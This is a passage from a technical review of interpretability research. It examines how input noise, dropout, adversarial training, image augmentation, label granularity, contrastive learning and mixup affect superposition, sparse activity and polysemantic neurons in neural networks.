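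The noise shifts $z_j$ by $u_j\cdot\varepsilon$, which is Gaussian with standard deviation $s_j = \sigma\lVert u_j\rVert$. Let $\eta_j$ be the resulting change in the neuron's output, and let $r = x - y$ be the error the network would make without noise. The average loss on one image is then

$$\lVert r\rVert^2 \;-\; 2\sum_j (r\cdot v_j)\,\mathbb{E}[\eta_j] \;+\; \sum_j \lVert v_j\rVert^2\,\mathbb{E}[\eta_j^2] \;+\; \sum_{j\neq k}(v_j\cdot v_k)\,\mathbb{E}[\eta_j\eta_k] .$$

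The first term is the ordinary reconstruction error, and the noise adds the other three. Their size depends on how far $z_j$ lies from zero, the ReLU's threshold:

| $z_j$, in units of $s_j$ | −2 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average change in output, $\mathbb{E}[\eta_j]/s_j$ | 0.01 | 0.08 | 0.40 | 0.08 | 0.01 |
| Average squared change, $\mathbb{E}[\eta_j^2]/s_j^2$ | 0.01 | 0.08 | 0.50 | 0.76 | 0.96 |

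The squared change explains why neurons should usually be off. If $z_j$ is far below zero, the noise almost never turns the neuron on, and the output stays at zero. If the neuron is on, nearly all the noise passes through. A neuron therefore lowers the loss only on images where its contribution to the reconstruction outweighs the noise it lets in. (The published formula for a neuron that is off omits the distance to the threshold and so overstates the squared change, but the ordering is the same.)

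Neurons should avoid the threshold because noise shifts their average output there. Near zero, the ReLU cuts off the downward half of the noise and keeps the upward half, so the output is too high on average. This bias almost disappears two standard deviations away on either side. The case for a wide margin is weaker when a neuron is on than when it is off, because the squared change keeps growing above the threshold. Bricken and colleagues acknowledge this trade-off. The bias can also raise or lower the loss, depending on the sign of $r\cdot v_j$.

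Doubling $u_j$ doubles both the signal and $s_j$, so larger input weights do not widen the margin relative to the noise. The neuron instead needs a pattern that matches a few images very strongly and most images hardly at all, and whether a pattern does this depends on the statistics of the data. The outputs of edge-like filters on natural images have high kurtosis, as noted earlier, so a threshold can separate them from Gaussian noise.

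The last term in the loss concerns pairs of neurons. If either neuron is far below its threshold, the term is close to zero. If both are well above it,

$$\mathbb{E}[\eta_j\eta_k] \approx \sigma^2\, u_j\cdot u_k .$$

Two neurons with similar input weights pick up the same noise. If their output weights are also similar, their errors add up instead of averaging out. The loss is lower if the neurons respond to different parts of the input or are rarely active at the same time.

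### What noisy training produced

Most experiments used 10,000 hidden neurons and the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10. The inputs were either the 3,072 raw pixel values or 256-dimensional embeddings from a network pretrained on ImageNet. The hidden layer was therefore much wider than the input, as in a sparse autoencoder but not a toy autoencoder, whose hidden layer is narrower than its input.

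On the embeddings, the fraction of neurons active on an average image fell steadily as the noise increased, and it varied less between batches. The biases became negative and settled near a common value, and the input weights settled near a common length. Replacing the 10,000 biases with a single shared one gave almost the same sparsity and reconstruction error. Only the most strongly driven neurons therefore stayed on, much as inhibitory neurons in the brain silence all but the most active cells.

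No neurons were dead at this point, meaning that every neuron responded to some input. If most had been dead, the network would in effect have been a smaller, dense one. When training with Adam, a common optimiser, continued after the sparse code had formed, many neurons did die, with no effect on the loss. The optimiser could also prevent sparsity altogether, as about half the neurons stayed active on the embeddings under plain stochastic gradient descent with a low learning rate and large batches.

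The networks also stayed sparse after Bricken and colleagues removed the noise. After 800 epochs of noisy training, they gradually reduced the noise to zero over the next 800, and the fraction of active neurons hardly changed. Reconstruction was as good as in networks trained without noise. In networks that classified the images instead, 66 per cent of neurons were active without noisy training, 55 per cent after training with $\sigma = 0.1$, and 45 per cent after $\sigma = 0.3$. Validation accuracy rose slightly, from 93.4 to 94.3 per cent, at both noise levels. At higher noise levels, some neurons died while the noise was being reduced, but too few to explain all the sparsity.

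In the networks trained on pixels, many neurons developed localised receptive fields, most clearly when $\sigma$ was between 0.3 and 1.5. Some resembled the oriented edges that Olshausen and Field had obtained by penalising activity. Others were centre-surround fields, like those of many retinal cells, which respond to a spot that differs from its surroundings. Bricken and colleagues compared these fields with biological ones only by eye.

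Results for the prediction about pairs of neurons were mixed. The noise in different neurons' outputs covaried less in networks trained with more noise. But by measures such as cosine similarity, the weights themselves did not become more orthogonal, and the structured filters were less orthogonal than the random-looking weights of a network trained without noise.

In 2011, Karklin and Simoncelli linked noise to receptive fields using a neuroscience model that encodes small patches of natural images with noisy neurons. The model learned each neuron's response function as well as its weights. The functions resembled ReLUs with negative biases, and more noise shifted the receptive fields from oriented edges to centre-surround. According to Bricken and colleagues, the model also had noise inside the network, a penalty on activity and a constraint on the weights. Their own experiments show that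 input noise alone is enough to produce both kinds of field. With an activity penalty and no noise, they obtained oriented edges but no centre-surround fields. They suggest that centre-surround fields suit noisy inputs because they cover less of the image and so collect less noise.

The effect carried over only partly to deeper networks. In a small three-layer language model, Bricken and colleagues added noise in front of each block of neurons and later removed it. At $\sigma = 3$, the fraction of active neurons fell from 17 to 6 per cent in the first layer, from 18 to 2 per cent in the second and from 30 to 13 per cent in the third, without a significant loss in performance. In AlexNet, noise on the pixels lowered validation accuracy from 82 to about 62 per cent. The apparent sparsity there came from dead neurons.

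### Sparse activity and single meanings

None of this shows that noise makes neurons monosemantic, because how often a neuron is active doesn't determine how many features it responds to. A neuron that responds to ten unrelated features, each present in one image in a thousand, is active on only about 1 per cent of images, whereas one that responds only to daylight might be active on most of them.

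Bricken and colleagues suggest that training with noise could remove polysemanticity, but they did not test this. A test could compare networks trained with and without noise on a score such as clarity, which measures how similar the images that most activate a neuron are. The localised receptive fields do not show whether noise removes polysemanticity, for the reason given earlier.

Theory does not settle this question either. In a wide layer, noise favours neurons that each match a distinctive pattern. In a narrow layer with more features than neurons, a network might respond to noise by dropping features, or it might keep them all and use negative biases to suppress both noise and interference. The experiments found sparse activity in networks with 100 to 100,000 neurons, but they did not count features.

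### Noise inside the network

Noise can also enter after the input, and this changes which code works best. Poole, Sohl-Dickstein and Ganguli (2014), in *Analyzing noise in autoencoders and deep networks*, compared noise at different points in an autoencoder with a linear readout. For a ReLU network, with the correction that Bricken and colleagues later made to the formula for input noise, the average added errors are:

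| Where the noise enters | Added error on one input |
|---|---|
| The network's input | $\sigma^2\sum_{j,k\ \text{on}} (u_j\cdot u_k)(v_j\cdot v_k)$ |
| Each neuron separately, before the ReLU | $\tau^2\sum_{j\ \text{on}} \lVert v_j\rVert^2$ |
| Each neuron separately, after the ReLU | $\tau^2\sum_{j} \lVert v_j\rVert^2$ |
| Dropout of neurons' outputs | $\frac{q}{1-q}\sum_j h_j^2\,\lVert v_j\rVert^2$ |

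Here $\tau^2$ is the variance of the noise in each neuron and $h_j$ is the neuron's output. The first two formulas hold for weak noise. Dropout is a training method that sets each neuron's output to zero with probability $q$ and scales up the remaining outputs to keep the average the same.

Noise added before the ReLU affects the output only through active neurons, so it favours sparse activity. Gaussian noise added after the ReLU causes the same error whether or not a neuron is active, so it acts as weight decay on the output weights and does not directly favour sparse activity.

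The effects of input noise and internal noise differ more when the network copies a neuron. Suppose $n$ neurons share the same input weights and each supplies $1/n$ of the original output. Noise at the network's input disturbs all the copies identically, so copying does not reduce the added error. Dropout, or any other noise that affects each neuron independently, partly averages out across the copies, which reduces the added error to $1/n$ of its original size. Noise inside the network therefore favours redundant codes.

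Marshall and Kirchner (2024), in *Understanding polysemanticity in neural networks through coding theory*, argue that this redundancy encourages polysemantic neurons. If each feature has its own neuron, dropout erases the feature whenever it removes that neuron. If each feature is spread over several neurons, the network can recover it from those that remain. Let $C$ be the amount of information a layer can carry without noise and $D$ the fraction of neurons that dropout removes. After $N$ such layers, a code without redundancy carries about

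$$C(1-D)^N ,$$

while a code with enough redundancy to correct the errors at every layer still carries about $C(1-D)$. With a dropout rate of 20 per cent and ten layers, that is 11 per cent of the original capacity compared with 80 per cent.

Redundancy requires polysemantic neurons only when neurons are scarce, because features spread across several neurons must then share them. A layer with spare neurons could give each feature three neurons of its own, which would be redundant and monosemantic.

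Marshall and Kirchner's experiments support the claim about redundancy but not the claim about polysemanticity. They measured how quickly the variance of an image autoencoder's activations falls from one principal component to the next. The variance fell faster with more dropout, so the activity was concentrated in fewer directions, as expected of a redundant code. But rotating the activations leaves these variances unchanged, so the measurements cannot show whether individual neurons are polysemantic.

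*Superposition as Lossy Compression* measured how dropout affects its entropy-based count of effective features. The networks had one hidden layer of 16 to 128 neurons and were trained on three small logical tasks. Dropout reduced the count by up to half, and narrow networks lost more than wide ones. The paper suggests that copies of important features use up space, so the network drops less important ones. If so, dropout could make neurons more polysemantic while reducing superposition. However, accuracy fell along with the feature count, so the networks may just have learned less. The experiment also did not test what individual neurons responded to.

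Networks can also reduce the effect of internal noise. When Bricken and colleagues added noise only before a later layer, the weights before that point grew very large, which made the noise small by comparison. Noise on the data doesn't allow this, because the network cannot change the scale of its inputs. But the work on incidental polysemanticity found that noise inside the network can still lead to polysemantic neurons, even when there are enough neurons for every feature.

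### Why overlap helps an attacker

An adversarial perturbation is chosen to point in the direction that does the most harm, which random noise seldom does. In image classifiers, adversarial changes too small for people to notice can turn a correct answer into a wrong one. Elhage and colleagues proposed that superposition contributes to this weakness.

The readout formula for the toy autoencoder shows how. Suppose an attacker changes the feature values by small amounts $\delta_j$ whose squares add up to at most $\epsilon^2$. Before the bias and the ReLU, the readout of feature $i$ changes by

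$$\sum_j (w_i\cdot w_j)\,\delta_j .$$

The attacker does best by making each $\delta_j$ proportional to the overlap $w_i\cdot w_j$. All the small contributions then have the same sign, and for directions of length one the change reaches

$$\epsilon\,\sqrt{\sum_j (w_i\cdot w_j)^2} \;=\; \frac{\epsilon}{\sqrt{D_i}} ,$$

where $D_i$ is the feature dimensionality. A feature with a dimension to itself changes by at most $\epsilon$, and only because the attacker has changed that feature directly. With 100 features spread evenly over 20 dimensions, $D_i$ is $1/5$ and the readout can change by $2.2\,\epsilon$. A random perturbation of the same size typically changes it by only about $0.2\,\epsilon$, because most of the contributions cancel.

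Inputs with such harmful combinations of features hardly ever occur during ordinary training, so they add little to the loss. A negative bias removes small amounts of interference but not a large coordinated sum. In a deep network, errors in one layer can also cause further errors in the next.

### Attacks that follow the geometry

Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition*, tested whether real attacks exploit overlap in this way. In their synthetic task, the inputs form $k$ groups, one for each class, and the correct class is the group with the largest sum. A linear layer $E$ compresses the input to $m$ dimensions, and a vector $c_A$ reads out the score for class $A$. The perturbation that most effectively raises the score of class $B$ relative to class $A$ is

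$$\delta \;\propto\; E^\top(c_B - c_A) .$$

If the class directions overlap, this perturbation also changes inputs from classes that seem unrelated to the attack. The researchers then generated attacks with projected gradient descent, a standard method that repeatedly moves the input in the direction that raises the loss. The attacks had cosine similarities of 0.92 to 0.97 with the predicted perturbations, compared with about zero for random perturbations.

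More classes per dimension made the networks more vulnerable. With two dimensions, accuracy under attack fell from 98.7 per cent for two classes to 75.8 per cent for four, 31.0 per cent for six and 11.1 per cent for eight. With five dimensions, it fell from 92.0 to 33.5 per cent over the same range of classes per dimension.

Correlations in the training data also affected how often an attack designed for one network worked on another. When the inputs were independent, networks trained from different starting weights arranged their classes differently, and only 5 per cent of attacks transferred. When the inputs followed a cycle in which neighbouring classes often occurred together, the networks learned nearly the same arrangement, and 98 per cent of attacks transferred. Attacks on real image classifiers often transfer too, and shared correlations in the training images could be one reason.

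Stevinson and colleagues found similar patterns in Vision Transformers with a narrow layer before the output. When that layer had two dimensions for the ten classes of CIFAR-10, the overlaps between class directions predicted an attack's effects on the uninvolved classes with a correlation of 0.89. With ten dimensions, the correlation fell to 0.16, but accuracy under attack rose only from 11.5 to 13.8 per cent. Overlap in that layer helps explain the form of an attack, but removing most of it leaves nearly all the vulnerability. The remaining vulnerability could come from overlap in earlier layers or from something else. Stevinson and colleagues claim that superposition is sufficient for vulnerability, but not that it is necessary.

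### Adversarial training

If overlap makes attacks effective, training against attacks might reduce the overlap. Adversarial training generates perturbed inputs during training and requires the network to handle them correctly. It minimises the average loss on the data, as ordinary training does, and also the loss under the worst perturbation within a given size.

Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, studied toy autoencoders with 100 features and 20 dimensions. Making the features sparser increased superposition and made the networks more vulnerable to adversarial changes, although vulnerability dipped where the features formed antipodal pairs. Gorton and Lewis then trained new networks on an equal mixture of clean and perturbed inputs, with perturbations a tenth as long as the input. At a given sparsity, these networks stored fewer features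 per dimension than the first ones.

Like Elhage and colleagues, they estimated the number of stored features from the squared lengths of the feature directions. But adversarial training could lower this estimate by shortening the directions without removing any features. The networks were also more robust than expected from their level of superposition, so the amount of superposition cannot fully explain their robustness, even in the toy model.

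To study real networks, Gorton and Lewis used ResNet-18 classifiers that other researchers had adversarially trained on ImageNet. They trained sparse autoencoders on four stages of each network and treated a lower reconstruction error, at the same number of active units, as a sign of less superposition. They could think of no other explanation for a lower error, but adversarial training might also concentrate the activity in fewer dimensions, which would make it easier to reconstruct whether or not the features overlap.

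*Superposition as Lossy Compression* used its count of effective features instead, and tested small fully connected networks, convolutional networks and ResNet-18 at several perturbation strengths. The direction of the effect depended on how hard the task was relative to the size of the network:

| Experiment | Change after adversarial training |
|---|---|
| Gorton and Lewis, toy autoencoders | Fewer features per dimension; in one comparison, about half the average interference |
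| Gorton and Lewis, ResNet-18 on ImageNet | Lower sparse autoencoder error in more robust networks |
| *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, small classifiers with two classes | Up to twice as many effective features |
| *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, small classifiers with ten classes | Up to 60 per cent fewer effective features |
| *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 | Up to 50 per cent fewer in early layers, up to four times as many in late layers |

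Stevinson and colleagues did not use adversarial training, so their work has no before-and-after comparison.

The two sets of results conflict on whether adversarial training always reduces superposition, but they may be consistent where the conditions are similar. In the small classifiers, harder tasks and narrower layers shifted the effect of adversarial training towards fewer features. The toy autoencoders have five times as many features as dimensions, and ImageNet has 1,000 classes compared with CIFAR-10's ten, so a reduction in both cases would fit that pattern. The pattern has exceptions. Some networks gained features under weak perturbations and lost them under strong ones, and a few two-class networks had fewer features than their three-class counterparts.

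The measures also differ. One counts effective features, which can increase without any superposition as long as the network still has fewer of them than neurons. The other, sparse autoencoder error, does not count features. Applying both measures to the same ResNet-18 networks would show whether the disagreement comes from the networks or the measures.

It also remains unclear how adversarial training affects individual neurons, because neither study measured how focused each neuron was before and after it. Other researchers have found that adversarially trained networks are often easier to interpret. Gorton and Lewis attribute this to reduced superposition, which would allow neurons to be monosemantic, but that explanation is harder to apply to the networks whose effective features increased.

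## Image augmentation and the choice of labels

Engineers who train image networks usually crop, flip, slightly rotate or recolour the pictures at random and keep the original labels, because a mirrored picture of a cow still shows a cow. This label-preserving augmentation changes how often features occur and which ones occur together, so it could also change how a network stores them. The evidence consists of proofs about small networks and one modest controlled experiment on image classifiers, which varied the labels as well as the augmentation.

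### What augmentation does to feature statistics

Flipping half of the images makes mirror-image features equally common. If 9 per cent of training images show a cow facing right and 1 per cent show a cow facing left, each appears in 5 per cent of the augmented images.

Crops make features rarer and weaken the correlations between them. Suppose cows and grass appear in the same 10 per cent of images, and a random crop keeps each with probability 0.7, independently. Each then appears in 7 per cent of the crops, and the correlation between them falls from 1 to about 0.68. Colour changes similarly weaken the link between an object and its usual colour. Rotations mostly add variation that does not affect the label.

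In the toy autoencoder, rarer features share dimensions more readily, and less correlated features are less likely to merge. But a classifier doesn't have to reconstruct its input. It can discard anything that doesn't help predict the label, such as the angle of a rotated picture, so these findings apply at most to the features that do help.

Shen, Bubeck and Gunasekar (2022), in *Data Augmentation as Feature Manipulation*, analysed which features a classifier learns. In their model, an image is a set of patches. One patch contains one of $K$ useful features, with feature $k$ appearing in a fraction $\rho_k$ of the images, and another contains strong random noise that is different in every image. The network can fit a training image either by learning its feature or by memorising its noise. Early in training, the overlap $g$ between a neuron's weights and feature $k$ grows roughly as

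$$\frac{dg}{dt} = \rho_k\, g^{\,q-1},$$

where $q \ge 3$ describes the shape of the activation function near zero. Learning the feature therefore takes a time proportional to $1/\rho_k$. Memorising an image takes a time proportional to $n/\sigma^q$, where $n$ is the number of training images and $\sigma$ the strength of the noise. The network learns the feature first only if

$$\rho_k \gg \frac{\sigma^q}{n}.$$

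An augmentation that turns each of $K$ features into every other one gives them all a frequency of $1/K$ and multiplies the number of images by $K$. For example, suppose two features have frequencies of 95 and 5 per cent, $\sigma^q/n$ is 0.1, and the threshold is sharp. Without augmentation, the threshold is 10 per cent, so the network memorises the images that contain the rare feature. With augmentation, both features have a frequency of 50 per cent and the threshold falls to 5 per cent, so the network learns both.

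Augmentation can also make a misleading feature harder to learn. When Shen and colleagues randomly shifted such a feature by up to two pixels in each epoch and left the rest of each image unchanged, test performance improved significantly.

Li, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Understanding Why Data Augmentation Improves Generalization*, prove a related result for augmentations that sometimes hide part of an object, such as crops. They assume each class has two identifying features, like the nose and tail of an aircraft, and that most images show both. A three-layer convolutional network learns only one feature per class without augmentation, but learns both if the augmentation sometimes hides one.

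Both proofs assume orthogonal features, and neither measures how many features a neuron responds to. If augmentation makes a classifier learn more features, a layer of fixed width has fewer neurons per feature, so augmentation could make neurons more polysemantic while improving accuracy.

### A controlled test on four classifiers

Dreyer and colleagues, who developed the clarity and polysemanticity scores described earlier, ran the most direct test. They trained four convolutional networks for 100 epochs on a subset of ImageNet with about 26 classes of animals and objects (the paper's class counts are inconsistent). The networks were ResNet34, ResNet50, and VGG-13 with and without batch normalisation, which standardises activations during training.

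Each network had three versions. One saw unaltered images, and another saw random crops and horizontal flips. The third, which the paper calls strong augmentation, added rotations of up to 10 degrees and random changes in sharpness. Dreyer and colleagues then scored each neuron in the penultimate layer on the 50 images that activated it most, using the vision model DINOv2 to compare the images. The table gives clarity first and polysemanticity second, in per cent:

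| Network | No augmentation | Crops and flips | Strong |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet34 | 45.3 / 89.7 | 45.0 / 91.4 | 44.5 / 91.5 |
| ResNet50 | 46.9 / 85.5 | 44.9 / 90.3 | 46.7 / 88.9 |
| VGG-13 | 34.3 / 84.6 | 41.8 / 83.0 | 42.1 / 83.7 |
| VGG-13, batch normalisation | 35.6 / 84.2 | 35.7 / 84.9 | 35.2 / 85.0 |

Dreyer and colleagues found no clear trend with stronger augmentation. Between no augmentation and strong augmentation, polysemanticity rose by 0.8 to 3.4 points in three networks and fell by 0.9 points in the fourth. Clarity changed by less than a point in three networks but rose by almost 8 points in VGG-13. Redundancy, which is how closely each neuron's images resemble those of the neuron most similar to it, changed by less than 3 points in every network.

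The paper gives no error margins for these scores, but another of its experiments shows how much they fluctuate during training. In a longer run, ResNet50's polysemanticity ranged from 85.9 to 90.1 per cent across five checkpoints, which is nearly as much as it varied between augmentations. VGG-13's clarity stayed between 41.8 and 42.7 per cent over 400 epochs, so its rise from 34.3 per cent is probably not a fluctuation of this kind. A different random start could still change the result, and the rise did not appear in the version with batch normalisation.

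Other changes to training moved the scores much further. Dreyer and colleagues tried a sparsity penalty, which added 80 times the average size of the nonzero activations in the penultimate layer to the loss. They also tried dropout of 40 per cent of neurons and, in a separate experiment, different labels. This table shows the resulting changes in clarity and polysemanticity, in percentage points:

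| Network | Sparsity penalty | Dropout | About 26 classes instead of 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet34 | +15.2 / −24.5 | −1.0 / +0.4 | +6.9 / +6.6 |
| ResNet50 | +8.7 / −1.6 | +0.8 / +0.3 | +14.5 / +2.1 |
| VGG-13 | +10.3 / −0.1 | +5.3 / +0.4 | +7.1 / −2.2 |
| VGG-13, batch normalisation | +12.4 / −13.0 | +4.1 / −6.3 | +1.5 / +1.9 |

With the penalty, ResNet34's polysemanticity fell from 91.5 to 67.0 per cent, a far larger change than any from augmentation. But in ResNet50 and VGG-13, the score hardly changed even with the penalty, so a stable score under augmentation is weak evidence that their neurons responded to the same things as before.

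Marshall and Kirchner argue that dropout encourages redundant codes and polysemantic neurons. In the dropout results, redundancy rose in both VGG networks, but polysemanticity did not rise appreciably in any of the four networks.

The design could have hidden an effect of augmentation. No version changed the colours, and even the strong augmentation was mild. The scores cover only the penultimate layer, where a classifier may already have discarded most information about position and orientation. DINOv2 may also be a poor model for comparing these images. Its developers trained it to give similar vectors to differently cropped and recoloured versions of an image, so it could miss the distinctions that augmentation affects. The choice of comparison model affected the results in *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models*, where SAE units still scored better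 than neurons with a different model, but the difference was less distinct.

Other measures do detect effects of augmentation. In *How Data Augmentation Shapes Neural Representations*, He, Williams and Harvey (2026) trained networks on CIFAR-10 with various augmentations and compared their responses to 10,000 unaltered test images. Before measuring the distance between two networks, they shifted, rescaled and rotated one set of responses to match the other as closely as possible. As augmentation grew stronger, the representations changed along smooth paths. But weak augmentation with patches of noise changed them only about as much as a new random seed did. Because this distance ignores rotation, it cannot show whether neurons became more or less monosemantic.

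### Coarse and fine labels

Changing the labels had a more consistent effect than augmentation. Dreyer and colleagues trained the same four architectures either to tell animals from objects or to distinguish all the classes. With more classes, clarity rose and redundancy fell in every network, and polysemanticity rose in three of the four.

Clarity and polysemanticity can rise together because clarity averages over all pairs of a neuron's top images, while polysemanticity compares two clusters of them. Suppose a neuron in the two-class network responds to animals in general, and every pair of its 50 top images has a similarity of 0.3. Its clarity is 0.3, and its polysemanticity is only about 0.09 because any two halves of the set look alike on average. Now suppose a neuron in the other network responds to beagles and flamingos, with 25 images of each, a similarity of 0.8 within each group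 and none between them. Its clarity is higher, at 0.39, because the images within each group are so alike, and its polysemanticity is 1 because the two groups are not alike at all.

Finer labels can also determine which features a network learns. In *Why Fine-grained Labels in Pretraining Benefit Generalization?*, Hong, Cui and colleagues (2024) study images that contain a feature of a broad class, such as the ear shape of cats, and a feature of a subclass, such as the fur of a Persian cat. They prove that a two-layer network trained on broad labels learns only the common features well, so it fails on many images that lack those features. With subclass labels, the network also learns the rarer features, because each one is typical of images with its label. They also pretrained a Vision Transformer on the same large image collection with labels of varying detail. Pretraining with more classes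 made the network more accurate after further training on the standard ImageNet classes.

In terms of the toy autoencoder, finer labels increase a feature's importance without changing its probability. More features should then be important enough to store, and the additional ones may have to share neurons.

This could explain the rise in polysemanticity, but the scores cannot confirm it, since a rotated code can have polysemantic neurons even without superposition. The layers also have at least 512 neurons, so 26 classes alone would not force neurons to be shared.

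The number of classes only roughly measures how demanding a task is. In *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, adversarial training also shifted networks more strongly towards fewer effective features on small pictures of clothing than on the same number of classes of handwritten digits, which are easier to classify.

### Contrastive learning

Augmentation has a more central role in contrastive learning, which uses no labels. The network sees two augmented views of an image, $x^+$ and $x^{++}$, and learns to give them similar representations while keeping other images apart. With $f(x)$ as the representation of $x$, the loss is

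$$-\tau\log\frac{e^{\langle f(x^+),\,f(x^{++})\rangle/\tau}}{\sum_{x} e^{\langle f(x^+),\,f(x)\rangle/\tau}},$$

where the sum includes $x^{++}$ and a batch of other images, and $\tau$ is a constant that controls how sharply the loss distinguishes them. Only what the two views have in common helps the network to match them, so the augmentation determines what is worth learning.

Wen and Li (2021), in *Toward Understanding the Feature Learning Process of Self-supervised Contrastive Learning*, analyse this for inputs of the form

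$$x = Mz + \xi .$$

The $d$ columns of $M$ are orthogonal feature directions, each spread over many pixels. Each feature value $z_j$ is $-1$, 0 or 1, and is nonzero with probability of order $(\log\log d)/d$, so few features are active at once. The term $\xi$ represents dense nuisance features. It is Gaussian noise in every pixel and is much larger in total than the sparse signal.

Without augmentation, the two views are identical, and the easiest way to match them is by their noise, which is large and differs between images. Wen and Li prove that the network's representation of $x$ then points in almost the same direction as its representation of the noise $\xi$ alone. The contrastive loss is close to zero, but the representation is useless for predicting anything that depends on the sparse features.

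The augmentation is a simplified version of cropping. It gives a random half of the pixels to one view and the rest to the other, and doubles the pixel values to make up for the missing half. Consider a neuron whose weights point along feature $j$. The noise in the two views is independent because it comes from different pixels, so the product of its contributions to the neuron's two outputs averages to zero. The feature contributes about $z_j$ in both views, so the product of its contributions averages about $\mathbb{E}[z_j^2]$. Training therefore strengthens the sparse features rather than the noise.

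The theorem also shows that in a layer with $d^{1.01}$ neurons, each neuron ends up responding strongly to at most a constant number of sparse features, and every feature has at least one neuron that responds strongly to it alone. This comes close to proving that augmentation produces monosemantic neurons, but only when there are more neurons than features, so superposition isn't needed. Wen and Li also raise the neurons' biases by hand during training to simplify the proof.

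In their experiments on CIFAR-10, contrastive networks trained only with crops kept dense mixtures of colours. Adding colour distortion made the neurons in most layers of AlexNet fire more sparsely. Networks trained with labels had sparse activity with or without augmentation. This difference could help explain why Dreyer and colleagues found so little in classifiers, where the labels already determine which variation to ignore.

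However, a neuron that fires sparsely does not necessarily have a single meaning. *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (2023) measured how well people could predict which images activate a neuron, and found no meaningful relation between this score and sparse activity across nine vision models. A weakness of this test is that people can do better than chance with almost no information about the neuron. In *Capability ≠ Interpretability* (2026), Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues repeated it for ResNet-50 with uninformative example images, and people still chose correctly 60 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

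The theorem also doesn't fully match how contrastive networks behave in practice. Their features are often highly polysemantic, according to *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), even though such training normally uses strong augmentation. This may be because the loss depends only on inner products, which rotation leaves unchanged. Wen and Li's network has a privileged basis because it applies an activation function just before the loss, but a network that ends in a linear layer has no privileged basis at that point.

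### Other comparisons of vision models

Dreyer and colleagues' experiment appears to be the only published one that scores the neurons or SAE units of vision models differing only in label-preserving augmentation. Colin and colleagues come closest to a large comparison, with six Vision Transformers. They showed people what activates an SAE unit and asked them to click where it would respond in a new picture. On a scale where 50 is chance, the units of a model trained on class labels scored 86, while those of four models of similar size trained without class labels scored between 71 and 80. But the models differ in training data, objectives and augmentation, so the result cannot be attributed to labels or augmentation alone.

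*Feature Evolution and Migration during Vision Transformer Training* (Järve, Khajuria and colleagues, 2026) follows SAE units through the layers of a network as it trains. Varying the size of the dataset had little effect on most of the paper's measures of how features move between layers. Researchers could use the same method on networks that start from identical weights and are trained on the same images with different augmentations.

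## Mixing and interpolating training examples

Mixing methods combine two training examples and usually their labels too, whereas crops and flips change one image at a time and keep its label. For example, a blend of a dog and a cat might be labelled half dog and half cat. Mixing whole domains in a corpus is different because it leaves every example intact. A short calculation suggests that blending examples should weaken the incentive to store features with overlap, though often only slightly. The published experiments don't test this prediction directly, since they measured accuracy, information or the image regions that classifiers rely on.

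### Three ways to mix

Mixup averages two examples. Zhang, Cisse and colleagues (2017), in *mixup*, draw two examples at random and train the network on

$$\tilde x = \lambda x_A + (1-\lambda)x_B, \qquad \tilde y = \lambda y_A + (1-\lambda)y_B ,$$

where $x_A$ and $x_B$ are the inputs. The labels $y_A$ and $y_B$ are vectors with a 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. The weight $\lambda$ changes during training and comes from a $\mathrm{Beta}(\alpha,\alpha)$ distribution. At $\alpha=1$, every weight between 0 and 1 is equally likely. When $\alpha$ is small, most weights lie close to 0 or 1, so one image dominates the blend. On ImageNet, values of $\alpha$ from 0.1 to 0.4 improved accuracy, while large values led to underfitting.

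CutMix pastes a rectangle from one image into another. Yun, Han and colleagues (2019), in *CutMix*, define it by

$$\tilde x = M\odot x_A + (1-M)\odot x_B, \qquad \tilde y = \lambda y_A + (1-\lambda)y_B .$$

The mask $M$ is 0 inside the rectangle and 1 elsewhere, and $\odot$ multiplies pixel by pixel. The rectangle's sides are $\sqrt{1-\lambda}$ times those of the image, so it covers a fraction $1-\lambda$ of the area. At $\lambda = 0.75$, for example, it has half the image's width and height. The patch keeps its position, so the top left corner of one image can only replace the top left corner of another.

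Manifold mixup interpolates hidden states. At each training step, Verma, Lamb and colleagues (2018), in *Manifold Mixup*, choose a layer $k$ at random, run both examples up to that layer, and continue with

$$\tilde h = \lambda\, g_k(x_A) + (1-\lambda)\, g_k(x_B),$$

where $g_k(x)$ is the layer's activation vector for input $x$. They mix the labels as in Mixup, which is the special case where $k$ is the input layer.

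All three methods make image classifiers more accurate. In Yun and colleagues' comparison, a ResNet-50 classified 76.3 per cent of ImageNet test images correctly after ordinary training, 77.4 per cent after Mixup and 78.6 per cent after CutMix. Verma and colleagues reduced the error of an 18-layer network on CIFAR-10 from 4.8 to 3.8 per cent with Mixup and to 3.0 per cent with manifold mixup.

### What averaging does to feature statistics

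The following calculation, which does not come from any of the papers on mixing, applies standard rules for sums of independent variables to features that are linear in the input, such as the difference in brightness between two neighbouring patches. The value of such a feature in a Mixup blend is the weighted average of its values in the two images.

Let $f$ and $f'$ be a feature's values in two independently drawn examples, measured from the feature's mean, and let $\kappa$ be its kurtosis. The value in the blend is $\tilde f = \lambda f + (1-\lambda)f'$. Its variance is $\lambda^2+(1-\lambda)^2$ times the original variance. The fourth cumulant, which is the excess kurtosis times the squared variance, is $\lambda^4+(1-\lambda)^4$ times its original value. The excess kurtosis of the blended feature is therefore

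$$\tilde\kappa - 3 = \frac{\lambda^4+(1-\lambda)^4}{\big(\lambda^2+(1-\lambda)^2\big)^2}\,(\kappa-3).$$

The factor is 0.5 at $\lambda = 0.5$, about 0.74 at $\lambda = 0.7$, and about 0.98 at $\lambda = 0.9$, so only fairly even blends change the kurtosis much.

A feature that is $+1$ or $-1$ with a total probability of 0.1, and otherwise 0, has a kurtosis $\kappa$ of 10. Blending two examples evenly lowers this to 6.5, still well above 3, the threshold for sharing dimensions in Scherlis and colleagues' quadratic model. In that model, features share dimensions when their importance lies within a certain range, and the top of the range is $(\kappa-1)/2$ times the bottom. Mixing shrinks this ratio from 4.5 to 2.75, so fewer features would share dimensions, but some still would.

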